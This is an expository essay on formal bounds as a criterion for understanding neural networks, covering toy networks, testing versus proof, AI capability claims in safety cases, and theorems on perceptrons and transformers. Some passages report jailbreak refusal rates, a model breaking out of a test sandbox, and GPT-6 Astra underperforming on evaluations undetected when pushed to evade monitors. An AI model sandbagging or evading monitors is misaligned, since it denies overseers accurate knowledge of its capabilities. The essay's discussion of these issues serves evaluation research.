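# Formal bounds on what a neural network can do, as a criterion for understanding it

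## Trained networks, formal analysis and what a criterion of understanding is

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a long list of numbers, called its weights. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the program does well on a large set of examples. Such networks now translate, write software and play board games. Some researchers hold that people understand a network when a formal analysis, meaning explicit mathematical reasoning from the network's definition, establishes what it can and cannot do. This is the formal criterion of understanding. Other researchers try to understand a network by explaining its inner workings, mainly through mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers the computation from the weights.

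According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers can in theory read every weight of a language model and record what each internal component does on any given prompt, but these numbers do not let them predict how the model will respond to new prompts. They have to run the model to find out. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, acknowledged in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". This gap in understanding remained in September 2026, when VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that every leading AI developer had a team assigned to work out what its own AI was doing.

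Here, "understanding" means people's understanding of AI systems. Whether the systems themselves understand anything is a separate debate. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the positions in that debate by whether they base understanding on behaviour, the organisation of internal states, or contact with the world through perception and action. Chen and Lombrozo point out that claims of machine understanding need an account of what would count as understanding. Settling that debate either way would not by itself let anyone predict what a given network will do on its next input.

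### Weights, units and training

The basic part of a network is the unit, which multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Without a nonlinear function like this, any stack of units would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

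A complete network can fit into a paragraph. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, and the simplest member of one family has ten weights. Its input is two numbers, $x_0$ and then $x_1$, and its task is to output the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers is just the smaller. ARC's researchers also made a version by hand, with every weight set to +1 or −1. It works like this:

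- After the first number, two units hold $a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $b=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$.
- After the second number, they hold $a'=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-a+b)$ and $b'=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+a-b)$.
- Position 0 gets the score $a'-b'$ and position 1 gets $b'-a'$. The higher score is the answer.

When the inputs are 3 and then 5, the first step gives $a=3$ and $b=0$, and the second gives $a'=2$ and $b'=0$. The scores are 2 and −2, and the answer is 0, the position of the 3.

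Today's language models are networks with billions or even trillions of weights, and most are variants of a design called the transformer. A transformer represents each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) as a list of numbers. In an attention step, it computes what share of information each token should take from each earlier token, then adds the resulting mixture to that token's list. In "the dog that chased the cats was tired", the list for "was" might take a large share from "dog". The weights determine how the transformer computes the shares and what information it passes along. Most transformers alternate attention steps with layers of simple units like the ones above.

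A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets these weights. In a language model they start at random values, and the model tries to predict the next word in a snippet of text. After each attempt, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this happens trillions of times. In Amodei's example, a food delivery app lets its user tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. But no programmer wrote the steps a language model follows when it summarises a financial document, and nobody can point to a line of code that made it pick one word over another.

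### The recipe and the network that comes out of it

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Students learn to follow such code in university courses. Lillicrap and Kording have all the weights and every elementary operation of the trained network, and can inspect any internal quantity, but neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

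Lillicrap and Kording argue that meaningful understanding has so far always needed a compact description, and that some skills may not have one. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, nobody knows a short way to state how good a position is, and any short list of rules leaves out many others that would still improve play. Image recognition seems similar. They report that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, do not readily shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people cannot interpret the shrunken versions either. They attribute this to the world the networks learn about, which contains many facts that no short principle generates, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. A system that relies on such facts has to store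 them.

"Understanding a neural network" can therefore mean understanding the recipe for making it or understanding the particular network that training produces. The recipe consists of the architecture (how the units connect), the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the learning rule. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that researchers concentrate on the recipe, at least for now.

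People know the recipe for making neural networks well enough to repeat and vary it, but not well enough to predict what it will produce. In Quanta Magazine's 2019 report *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks*, the mathematician Boris Hanin described designers who often pick an architecture by trial and error. Nguyen still considers it partly open why larger networks tend to generalise better and why the standard training method succeeds at all. The worries that drive the subject are about the particular model a company is about to release, so the formal criterion is a claim about trained networks.

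Lillicrap and Kording's argument also implies that a formal description of a network is not enough for understanding it. A list of weights, together with the rules for combining them, is an exact and complete formal description from which every output follows by arithmetic, yet someone can have it without understanding the network. The criterion should therefore require a conclusion that covers many inputs at once, preferably one that takes less work to reach than trying them all.

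Their pessimism about compactness may not carry over to proofs. A whole skill may have no short description even though some facts about it have short proofs. A proof that a Go program never places a stone on an occupied point might take a page, even if nobody can use fewer than a million numbers to describe how the program judges a position.

### What a formal analysis is, and what "sound" means

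The hand-made network with ten weights is small enough to analyse completely. For any number $z$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$. So $a-b=x_0$ for every $x_0$, and the second step simplifies to $a'=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$ and $b'=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$. By the same identity, the score for position 0 is $x_1-x_0$ and the score for position 1 is $x_0-x_1$. Position 0 has the higher score exactly when $x_0$ is the smaller number. This short proof covers infinitely many pairs, but it assumes exact arithmetic, which a computer only approximates.

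Such reasoning is possible because, as Nguyen notes, mathematics and code specify a network completely. The equations define the network, so they can't misdescribe it the way a physicist's equations can misdescribe a real pendulum. According to Nguyen, networks are hard to predict mainly because people struggle to make sense of them.

A method of analysis is sound if every conclusion it produces is true. Testing is not sound. For example, training left the same small network with slightly uneven weights, and ARC's researchers calculated from them that it errs on about one random pair in 13,000, when the two numbers are nearly equal. Anyone who tested it on 1,000 random pairs would see no errors more than nine times in ten, and might well conclude, falsely, that it never errs.

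A sound method can still be uninformative. For example, a method that only ever proves "accuracy is at least 0%" is sound. A proved limit like this is called a bound, and a bound that rules nothing out is vacuous. Completeness therefore matters too. A method is complete if it finds a proof whenever one exists. Both notions also apply to explanations. In *A SAT-centered XAI method for Deep Learning based Video Understanding* (2025), an explanation is sound if the factors it lists guarantee the network's output, and a method is complete if it finds a valid explanation whenever there is one.

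Any proof also holds only relative to what went into it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists these inputs as a property, a model of the system, assumptions, simplifications and a match between the model and the system in use, and treats these limits as the conditions under which formal evidence is meaningful. The size of the network is the more immediate problem. ARC's researchers believe that they more or less fully understand a 32-weight network from their collection, by a demanding standard of their own, but they have so far failed to understand one with 432 weights.

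### The many meanings of "interpretable"

One reason to want a formal standard of understanding is that the informal ones have been loose. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that machine learning researchers regularly called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. They wanted different things from interpretability: grounds for trust, clues about causes, help for human decision-makers, a check on fairness, or assurance that a model would work in new circumstances. One of Lipton's examples shows why good test results were not enough for them. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk. This matched the data, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost the care that was keeping them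 alive.

The properties said to make a model interpretable varied just as much. Lipton separates simulatability, where a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, from decomposability, where every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, which are weighted sums, one can prove that training reaches a unique solution. Post-hoc explanations accompany an output without revealing how the model computed it. Examples include verbal justifications and saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. The common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not depends on which meaning is used, since no one can work through a weighted sum with enough terms in reasonable time.

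The formal criterion differs from all of these. It doesn't require that anyone be able to work through the network's calculation, or that individual weights mean anything. Algorithmic transparency is the closest, since it also relies on theorems, but those theorems are about the training procedure, while the formal criterion requires theorems about the trained network.

Lipton's warning about post-hoc explanations is closest to the motive for the criterion. Developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. He describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second learns to produce explanations like those human players gave. These explanations can sound right without describing what the first model does. A proof's validity, by contrast, does not depend on whether anyone finds it convincing. Jason Gross, who works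 on software verification and mechanistic interpretability, applied this to automated research in a podcast interview (Filan, 2025, *40*). OpenAI had used one language model to label the neurons (units) of another, and Gross found it hard to say how far to trust the labels. If an automated system instead produced a proof about the network's performance, researchers could grade the depth of the system's understanding by the length of the proof and the quality of the bound.

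Lipton's essay also provides the basis for an objection to the formal criterion. Lipton observes that people ask for interpretations when they care about something they struggle to state formally. A hiring algorithm should be ethical and legal as well as productive, and nobody has a formula for "ethical". But a proof needs an exact statement of the property to be proved, so the criterion seems to work best where the demand for interpretation is weakest. Nguyen reports a similar limit in practice, that formal verification (proving that a system meets a stated requirement) is hard to scale to modern networks or else works mostly where people can say precisely what correct behaviour is. This is a strong objection to expecting the criterion to cover everything people want from understanding. It is weaker where the property is easy to state but hard to establish, for instance that a controller's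 output never exceeds a certain value.

### Three versions of the criterion

The strength of the claim depends on whether the criterion is meant as a necessary condition for understanding, a sufficient condition or a measure. A necessary condition is one that everyone who understands must meet. Knowing the alphabet, for example, is necessary for reading English but far from sufficient. A sufficient condition guarantees understanding in anyone who meets it, just as winning the world chess championship guarantees that someone is good at chess, though many good players never win it. A measure assigns degrees, as a thermometer does, and can be useful even if no point on its scale marks where understanding begins.

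The formal criterion comes in three versions:

- Strong: people understand a trained network if, and only if, they have a formal analysis of what it can and cannot do.
- Graded: the shorter the analysis and the tighter its bounds (the closer they come to the true values), the better the understanding.
- Modest: a formal analysis is one test that an explanation should pass, however its authors arrived at it.

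It is hard to find anyone who explicitly states the strong version. Gross comes close to stating half of it when he tells Filan that nobody gets proofs of reasonable size without understanding. If he is right, a short proof is enough to show understanding. The strong version also requires that people without a proof lack understanding, which does not follow from his remark.

The graded version has clearer backing. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), with Gross as lead author, used the tightness of proved bounds to grade how faithful an interpretation was to the network. The slides of a talk on this work, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), are subtitled "Measuring Quality of Understanding with a Compression-Based Metric". *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes up the same technique in line with the modest version, as a way to assess explanations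 that researchers obtained by other methods. A defender of the graded version would take a long proof with a loose bound to mean that the understanding is poor, whereas on the modest version it is evidence against one explanation, to be weighed with any evidence for it.

All three versions leave open who has to understand the analysis. A computer can check a proof that no person could read. Similarly, ARC's *Competing with sampling* endorses a "full, algorithmic understanding" whose explanations may be as large and incomprehensible as the network. Someone who has only the checker's result knows that the network has a certain property but may not know how the proof works. Defenders of the strong version have to decide whether that person understands the network.

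## What it means to say that a network can or cannot do something

All three versions of the formal criterion refer to what a network can and cannot do. Claims that a network can do something need very different evidence from claims that it cannot, and neither kind of claim has a definite meaning until someone specifies which inputs count and what the claim is about.

### "Can", "cannot" and "on average"

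Let $f$ be a network, $D$ the domain (the set of inputs that count) and $B$ a behaviour, such as giving a wrong answer. Then:

- "$f$ can do $B$" means that $f$ does $B$ on at least one input in the domain, or $\exists x\in D:\ B(x,f(x))$.
- "$f$ cannot do $B$" means that $f$ does $B$ on no input in the domain, or $\forall x\in D:\ \neg B(x,f(x))$.

A single example is enough to prove that a network can do something. If someone finds one pair of numbers on which ARC's trained ten-weight network picks the wrong position, that proves the network can err, and anyone can check by running it. Examples can prove that a network cannot do something only if they cover the whole domain, because any untested input might be the exception. Nobody can test infinitely many pairs of numbers, so showing that the hand-made version never errs required a proof.

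In ordinary speech, saying that a network "can" do something often means more than that it has done it once. A network that outputs 56 when asked for 7 × 8 may not be able to multiply, since it might output 56 whatever the question. "It can multiply" means that it gets all or nearly all products right, which one example doesn't prove. One success is better evidence when luck is an unlikely explanation, as when a model breaks into a well-protected computer.

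Many claims about skill are really about averages. They need a probability distribution $P$ over the inputs and a score $s$, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The claim is then that the expected score is at least some number $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,[\,s(x,f(x))\,]\ \ge\ b.$$

A lower bound on a network's average accuracy can still allow errors on some inputs. If a domain has a million equally likely inputs, an accuracy of at least 99.9% allows up to 1,000 errors. The bound would have to be above 99.9999% to rule out every error.

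Language models usually draw each token at random, and the standard formula, softmax, gives every token a probability above zero. Strictly speaking, then, every such model can write every possible text, including a working plan for any crime. To be useful, a claim that a model cannot do something has to mean that the probability of the behaviour does not exceed some small threshold for any input in the domain.

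### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose testers draw 10,000 inputs at random from $P$ and see no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0003. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the network fails at most about 3 times in 10,000. That still allows up to about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one in a billion, they would need about three billion tests without a failure.

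The trained ten-weight network, which errs on about one random pair in 13,000, would pass all 10,000 tests nearly half the time.

The limit also holds only for the distribution the testers drew from. Anyone who feeds the small network pairs of nearly equal numbers will see errors far more often. People who attack AI systems look for such inputs on purpose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. This is a large improvement on average, but an attacker needs only one request that gets through, and can send it again. OpenAI also runs separate classifiers (programs that flag harmful requests) around the model.

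### Architectures, training procedures, weights and deployed systems

People say that "the model" cannot do something when they may have any of four things in mind.

| What the claim is about | What "it cannot do $B$" means |
|---|---|
| An architecture | No setting of the weights gives a network that does $B$ |
| A training procedure | No run of the procedure, whatever its random start, ends in a network that does $B$ |
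| One set of weights | This particular network does $B$ on no input in the domain |
| A deployed system | The network never does $B$ in use, given its prompts, tools, safeguards and any further training |

If an architecture cannot do something, no network with that architecture can do it, regardless of training. Some theorems establish limits of this kind. But a network's errors do not show that its architecture cannot do the task perfectly. ARC's two ten-weight networks share an architecture, yet the trained one makes errors and the hand-made one, in exact arithmetic, does not. The trained network's errors also do not show that its training procedure can never produce a flawless network.

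A claim that a network cannot do something may no longer be true once the network is given tools. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which is about AI systems that might covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, gives what it calls a trivial example. The architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early language model, show that it cannot process audio. But if a developer put a speech-to-text program in front of GPT-2, the combined system would answer spoken questions. The paper adds that a highly autonomous system could acquire such tools without its developer intending it.

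Safeguards work in the opposite direction. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several variants of a later model, all built on the same checkpoint (saved set of weights). An early variant without the outer classifiers rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused throughout. Anthropic sells one model under two names. The commentator Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.2 with more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. The claim that the model cannot help with a particular request might therefore be true of Fable but false of Mythos.

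For a fixed network on a fixed domain, refusing to do something is no different from being unable to do it, since in both cases the behaviour never occurs. The difference appears only when someone widens the domain with new prompts, removes a filter or trains the weights further, because a model that refuses may then comply, while one that is unable still fails. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates a system that is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used" from one that is capable but restricted. However, it counts refusals that developers observed "across tested scenarios" as incapability, which seems generous, because further training might remove them.

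### How developers argue that a model cannot do something

AI companies regularly claim that their most capable models cannot do certain things, and they support these claims with tests and expert judgement. Many of these claims are part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on the argument that the system is too weak to cause serious harm (an "inability argument"). Once systems crossed dangerous capability thresholds, developers would instead have to argue that nobody would use those capabilities to cause unacceptable harm.

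*Safety Cases* (2024) describes how such an argument usually goes. A red team, playing the part of attackers, lists ways in which users or the AI itself could cause a catastrophe if the system had no restrictions. The team then designs proxy tasks that any system able to carry out those plans could also do. Developers fine-tune the model, or train it further, on these tasks and find that it still fails. To complete the argument, they must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do, that later changes will not give it the missing abilities, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers.

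This replaces a claim about every possible plan with a claim about a few tasks. The replacement can go wrong in several ways, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. The evaluators may overlook a capability that matters, or leave it untested. The tests may be unlike real use. And the evaluators may not get the model to perform at its best, a problem known as insufficient elicitation. Suppose a model counts as able to do a task if some set-up $e$ (a choice of prompts, tools and computing time) makes it succeed with probability at least $b$. Then "it cannot do the task" means

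$$\text{for every set-up } e,\quad \Pr[\,f \text{ succeeds with } e\,]<b.$$

Evaluators try a few set-ups, but the claim covers all of them, including those that nobody has invented yet.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without detection. OpenAI had mostly instructed the model to do this, so the finding is not evidence that Astra sandbags unprompted. But it does make a failed test weaker evidence of inability than it seems, even when the model is monitored.

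OpenAI's internal rules define a "Critical" level of cyber capability. One way for a model to reach it is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them, without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI no longer had good enough grounds to say that Astra could not reach it, but had not shown that it could.

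By 1 September OpenAI had better evidence. Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during one evaluation, and in expert-led tests it broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. Each working attack directly proves that the model can carry out such an attack. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, although how many systems count as "many" is a matter of judgement. It also noted that its published benchmark results came from a special access programme, not from the model's default configuration. According to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google also could not rule out, in its more recent assessment, that Gemini 4 Argon had reached various thresholds.

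Anthropic makes a claim of the harder kind about Claude Opus 5.5. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it could replace the highly specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats Opus 5.5 as falling short of this threshold because it differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model.

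The judgement on Opus 5.5 depends partly on the one about Mythos 5.1, which outsiders have examined. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably did not reach CB-2, but finds the supporting evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in an automated test of RNA sequence design had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model may have been able to score higher. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked any third party to check the claim. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) did test Opus 5.5 in another area, AI research and development, using five tasks over ten business days. It stated that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

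The threshold for CB-2 is also unclear. In an exercise with the newer Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Anthropic again judged the model to be below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict. A proof that a model is below CB-2 would also need an exact threshold.

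Claims about what future models cannot do are even riskier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, but GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, at a median cost of $168, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If the attempts were independent, the model's success rate on that network is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. AISI stressed that its results show the models' minimum capabilities and not their upper limits, which is true of capability tests in general.

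Still, if a model fails well-designed tests after serious attempts at elicitation, it is more probable that the model cannot do the task, and the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 accepted Anthropic's conclusion on such grounds. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* notes that an inability argument could in theory be based on an understanding of the system instead, as with GPT-2 and audio. A formal analysis would be an argument of this type. The GPT-2 case is easy because the network has no way of receiving sound, but so far no comparably simple fact rules out skill at designing weapons.

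### Bounds that rule nothing out

A proof removes the uncertainty of testing, but a proved claim can be useless, so having a formal analysis of a network is not sufficient for understanding it. A naive form of the criterion requires only a proof of something true about what the network can or cannot do. The vacuous bound "accuracy is at least 0%" meets this requirement. So does a proof that the ten-weight network can only answer position 0 or position 1, which is easy because the network has only two scores to choose between. A person who knew only these facts would not understand the network.

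The obvious fix is to require, at a minimum, that the claim be false of some other network with the same architecture, since otherwise it contains no information about what training produced. "Accuracy is at least 0%" fails this requirement. A bound of 40% on the two-number task passes, because it excludes a network that always picks the wrong position. It is still a poor bound because it does not show that the network uses the numbers, as a bound of 99% would. A network that ignored its input and always answered "position 0" would be right on half of all random pairs.

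Shrinking a claim's domain can also make the claim uninformative. "The network never errs on any input in $D$" becomes easier to prove as $D$ gets smaller, and if $D$ is empty, the claim is true of every network. A high percentage therefore means little unless we know which inputs it covers.

Even a tight bound on a large domain concerns only one property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Someone who has proved that a network is right on at least 99% of inputs may not know which inputs it gets wrong, or what it does on them. This is a problem for the strong version of the criterion, which requires an analysis of "what the network can and cannot do".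 The requirement is trivial if a proof about any one property is enough, but impossible to meet if every property needs a separate proof, because even a small network has endlessly many. A defender of the strong version has to choose which properties matter and how tight the bound on each must be.

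## Bounds on whole classes of networks

The best-known proofs about what neural networks cannot do cover whole architectures, so applying them doesn't require inspecting or even training a network. If knowing what a network cannot do amounts to understanding it, these theorems should give some understanding of every network they cover.

### Minsky and Papert's perceptrons

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied a kind of learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the late 1950s. Its last stage is a threshold unit, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a unit with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ did compute it. Then:

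- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so $0\le t$.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so $w_1>t$.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so $w_2>t$.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so $w_1+w_2\le t$.

The two middle lines imply $w_1+w_2>2t$. Since $t$ is not negative, $2t\ge t$, so $w_1+w_2>t$, which contradicts the last line. No choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four lines, so every threshold unit gets at most three of the four cases right. This bound is tight, because a unit with both weights at 1 and a threshold of 0.5 is wrong only when both inputs are 1.

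Most of the book is about larger machines, in which the threshold unit receives a yes-or-no signal from each of many detectors, and each detector is connected to some of the points of an image. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can compute parity (whether the number of black points is odd) only if at least one detector is connected to every point. Suppose each detector is connected to at most $k$ of the $n$ points. Rearranging the points does not change the parity, so the machine's weighted sum, averaged over all rearrangements, must still be above $t$ for odd numbers of black points and not above it for even ones. This average is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the number $m$ of black points. It must cross the threshold $n$ times as $m$ goes from 0 to $n$, but a polynomial of degree $k$ can cross it at most $k$ times, so $k$ must be at least $n$. They also proved that to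 compute connectedness (whether the black points form a single connected figure), at least one detector must be connected to a number of points that grows with the size of the image.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output removes the XOR limit. Let a hidden unit $h$ output 1 only when both inputs are 1, and let the output unit test whether $x_1+x_2-2h$ is above 0.5. This gives the right answer in all four cases. Minsky and Papert knew that networks of threshold units could compute any such function, but nobody had a good way to train the hidden units. In a 1971 report they wrote that they believed machines with hidden layers could do "little more than can a low order perceptron". In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues, who had trained such networks successfully, called the pessimism about them misplaced. The 1969 theorems are still true, but Minsky and Papert were wrong to guess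 that similar limits would apply to networks with hidden layers.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Theorists now ask the same kind of question about transformers. They usually treat a task as a formal language, a set of strings that the network must tell apart from all others. Lena Strobl and colleagues surveyed this work in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* Parity is again a standard example, here the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s.

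Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no transformer with hard attention can recognise parity. With hard attention, each attention step takes information only from the position with the highest score. For any such transformer, the proof constructs strings that it must get wrong. The proof first fixes a few input symbols so that they attract the first layer's attention, then a few more for the second layer, and so on. After this, the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. Flipping any remaining symbol changes the parity, so in a long enough string, flipping one that the output does not depend on changes the correct answer but not the transformer's.

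Real transformers use soft attention, which does mix positions. Hahn proved a weaker result for these, that if a single symbol can decide the answer, the transformer's confidence falls towards chance level as strings get longer. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) then constructed a transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy. They made its confidence as high as they liked by using layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the numbers inside a transformer. So the impossibility proof for hard attention doesn't apply to the transformers people use. Even so, trained transformers regularly fail at parity on strings longer than those in their training data, because training does not find the weights that would work.

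Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a more general limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if networks of threshold units can solve it at every input length, using a fixed number of layers and a number of units that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. Parity is one such problem. A transformer processes all its tokens in parallel and has the same number of layers however long the text is, so it has trouble with problems that need more sequential steps as the input grows. Tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements seems to be such a problem, as does working out whether a deeply nested formula of "and", "or" and "not" is true.

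I write "seems" because nobody has proved that these two problems lie outside TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe they do, but the claim that a transformer cannot solve them in one pass depends on this conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal also assumed limited precision, with the number of bits in each stored number growing only as the logarithm of the input length. But Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, obtained the same limit at levels of precision that "go far beyond what is practical to compute with".

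Theorems like these can cover all weights because, past a certain point, finer weights do not help. *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets* (Maass, 1997) shows this for older kinds of networks with a fixed number of layers. If the function applied in each unit is piecewise linear, like the ReLU, then a somewhat larger network of threshold units with weights of −1, 0 and 1 can compute the same yes-or-no function, whatever real weights the original had. This result depends on the shape of that function. Maass cites a construction by Sontag in which a smooth function lets a network of only two units compute any yes-or-no function of its inputs, if the weights are large enough.

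### Writing out intermediate steps

The TC⁰ limit no longer applies once a transformer writes out intermediate steps before answering (a "chain of thought"). Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a longer chain lets it perform more steps in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal, among others, proved that such transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. With enough written steps, the architecture can in principle solve any problem a computer can.

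Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, pointed out that these proofs show only that suitable weights exist. They asked which tasks a transformer can learn from short examples and then perform on longer ones. They proved that, with standard ways of marking token positions and a fixed vocabulary, the tasks for which this is theoretically guaranteed stay within TC⁰, even with written steps. This limit disappears if the vocabulary can grow with the problem. Their construction gives each position its own "signpost" token, so the network can reliably refer back to it, and records each change to a value along with the old value.

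Experiments on small transformers with 25 million weights tested these ideas. On parity, a model trained on lengths up to 30 still worked at length 60 when its written steps recorded changes of value, while a model with ordinary written steps failed. On tracking five objects, signposts alone were enough to reach 1.7 times the training length. So even for one architecture and one task, whether the network can do the task may depend on the format of its written steps.

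### Predicting which tasks carry over to longer inputs

Length generalisation is the ability of a network trained on short inputs to work on long ones. A theory of it has to account for what training produces, so it comes closer to describing trained networks than the TC⁰ theorem does. The most successful theory so far uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, then add, subtract and compare these counts. A short C-RASP program can check whether an input has more a's than b's, but no C-RASP program can compute parity.

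Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, studied an idealised learner. The learner is given the correct output for every input up to some length and picks a transformer that fits all of them, while keeping a measure of the transformer's complexity nearly as low as possible. They proved that if a C-RASP program for the task exists, this learner eventually produces transformers that are also correct on inputs up to twice the training length. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes an error at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough, only correct ones remain.

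The same paper explains why copying is hard. If a long input is split in half, a transformer of the kind the theorem covers uses only a few bits of information about the first half when computing on the second, and that number grows as the logarithm of the length. Copying an arbitrary string would require all the information in the first half. Copying is easier when no token occurs twice, because the network can search for the token it has just copied and output the one that came after it.

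Huang and colleagues tested these predictions by training transformers on inputs of length up to 50 and testing them on lengths up to 150. Of 17 regular languages (those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise), they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised on all the languages except those four. One of the four looks easy, since it only requires deciding whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes one token at a time, do well on all 17. All of these languages are in TC⁰, so the TC⁰ theorem could not have predicted any of the failures. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for training lengths up to 200 and test lengths up to 500.

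In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) discuss an apparent counterexample to the C-RASP hypothesis, which holds that transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly the tasks with a C-RASP program. The task is parity restricted to strings with at most $k$ a's. A C-RASP program can list the allowed even counts, yet trained transformers fail even when $k$ is only 50. They respond that the hypothesis leaves out the amount of training data. For two restricted forms of C-RASP, they prove that a number of examples exponential in the length of the program is enough. The program for restricted parity has a length proportional to $k$, so the number of examples may be enormous. A program that checks for more than $k$ a's is much shorter, because it only has to contain the digits of $k$, and transformers do generalise on that task.

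This answer is plausible but incomplete. Zetzsche and colleagues note that their theorem gives an upper bound. It proves that exponentially many examples are enough for restricted parity, but not that fewer would fail. The theorem therefore makes the observed failure less surprising, but doesn't prove that it had to happen.

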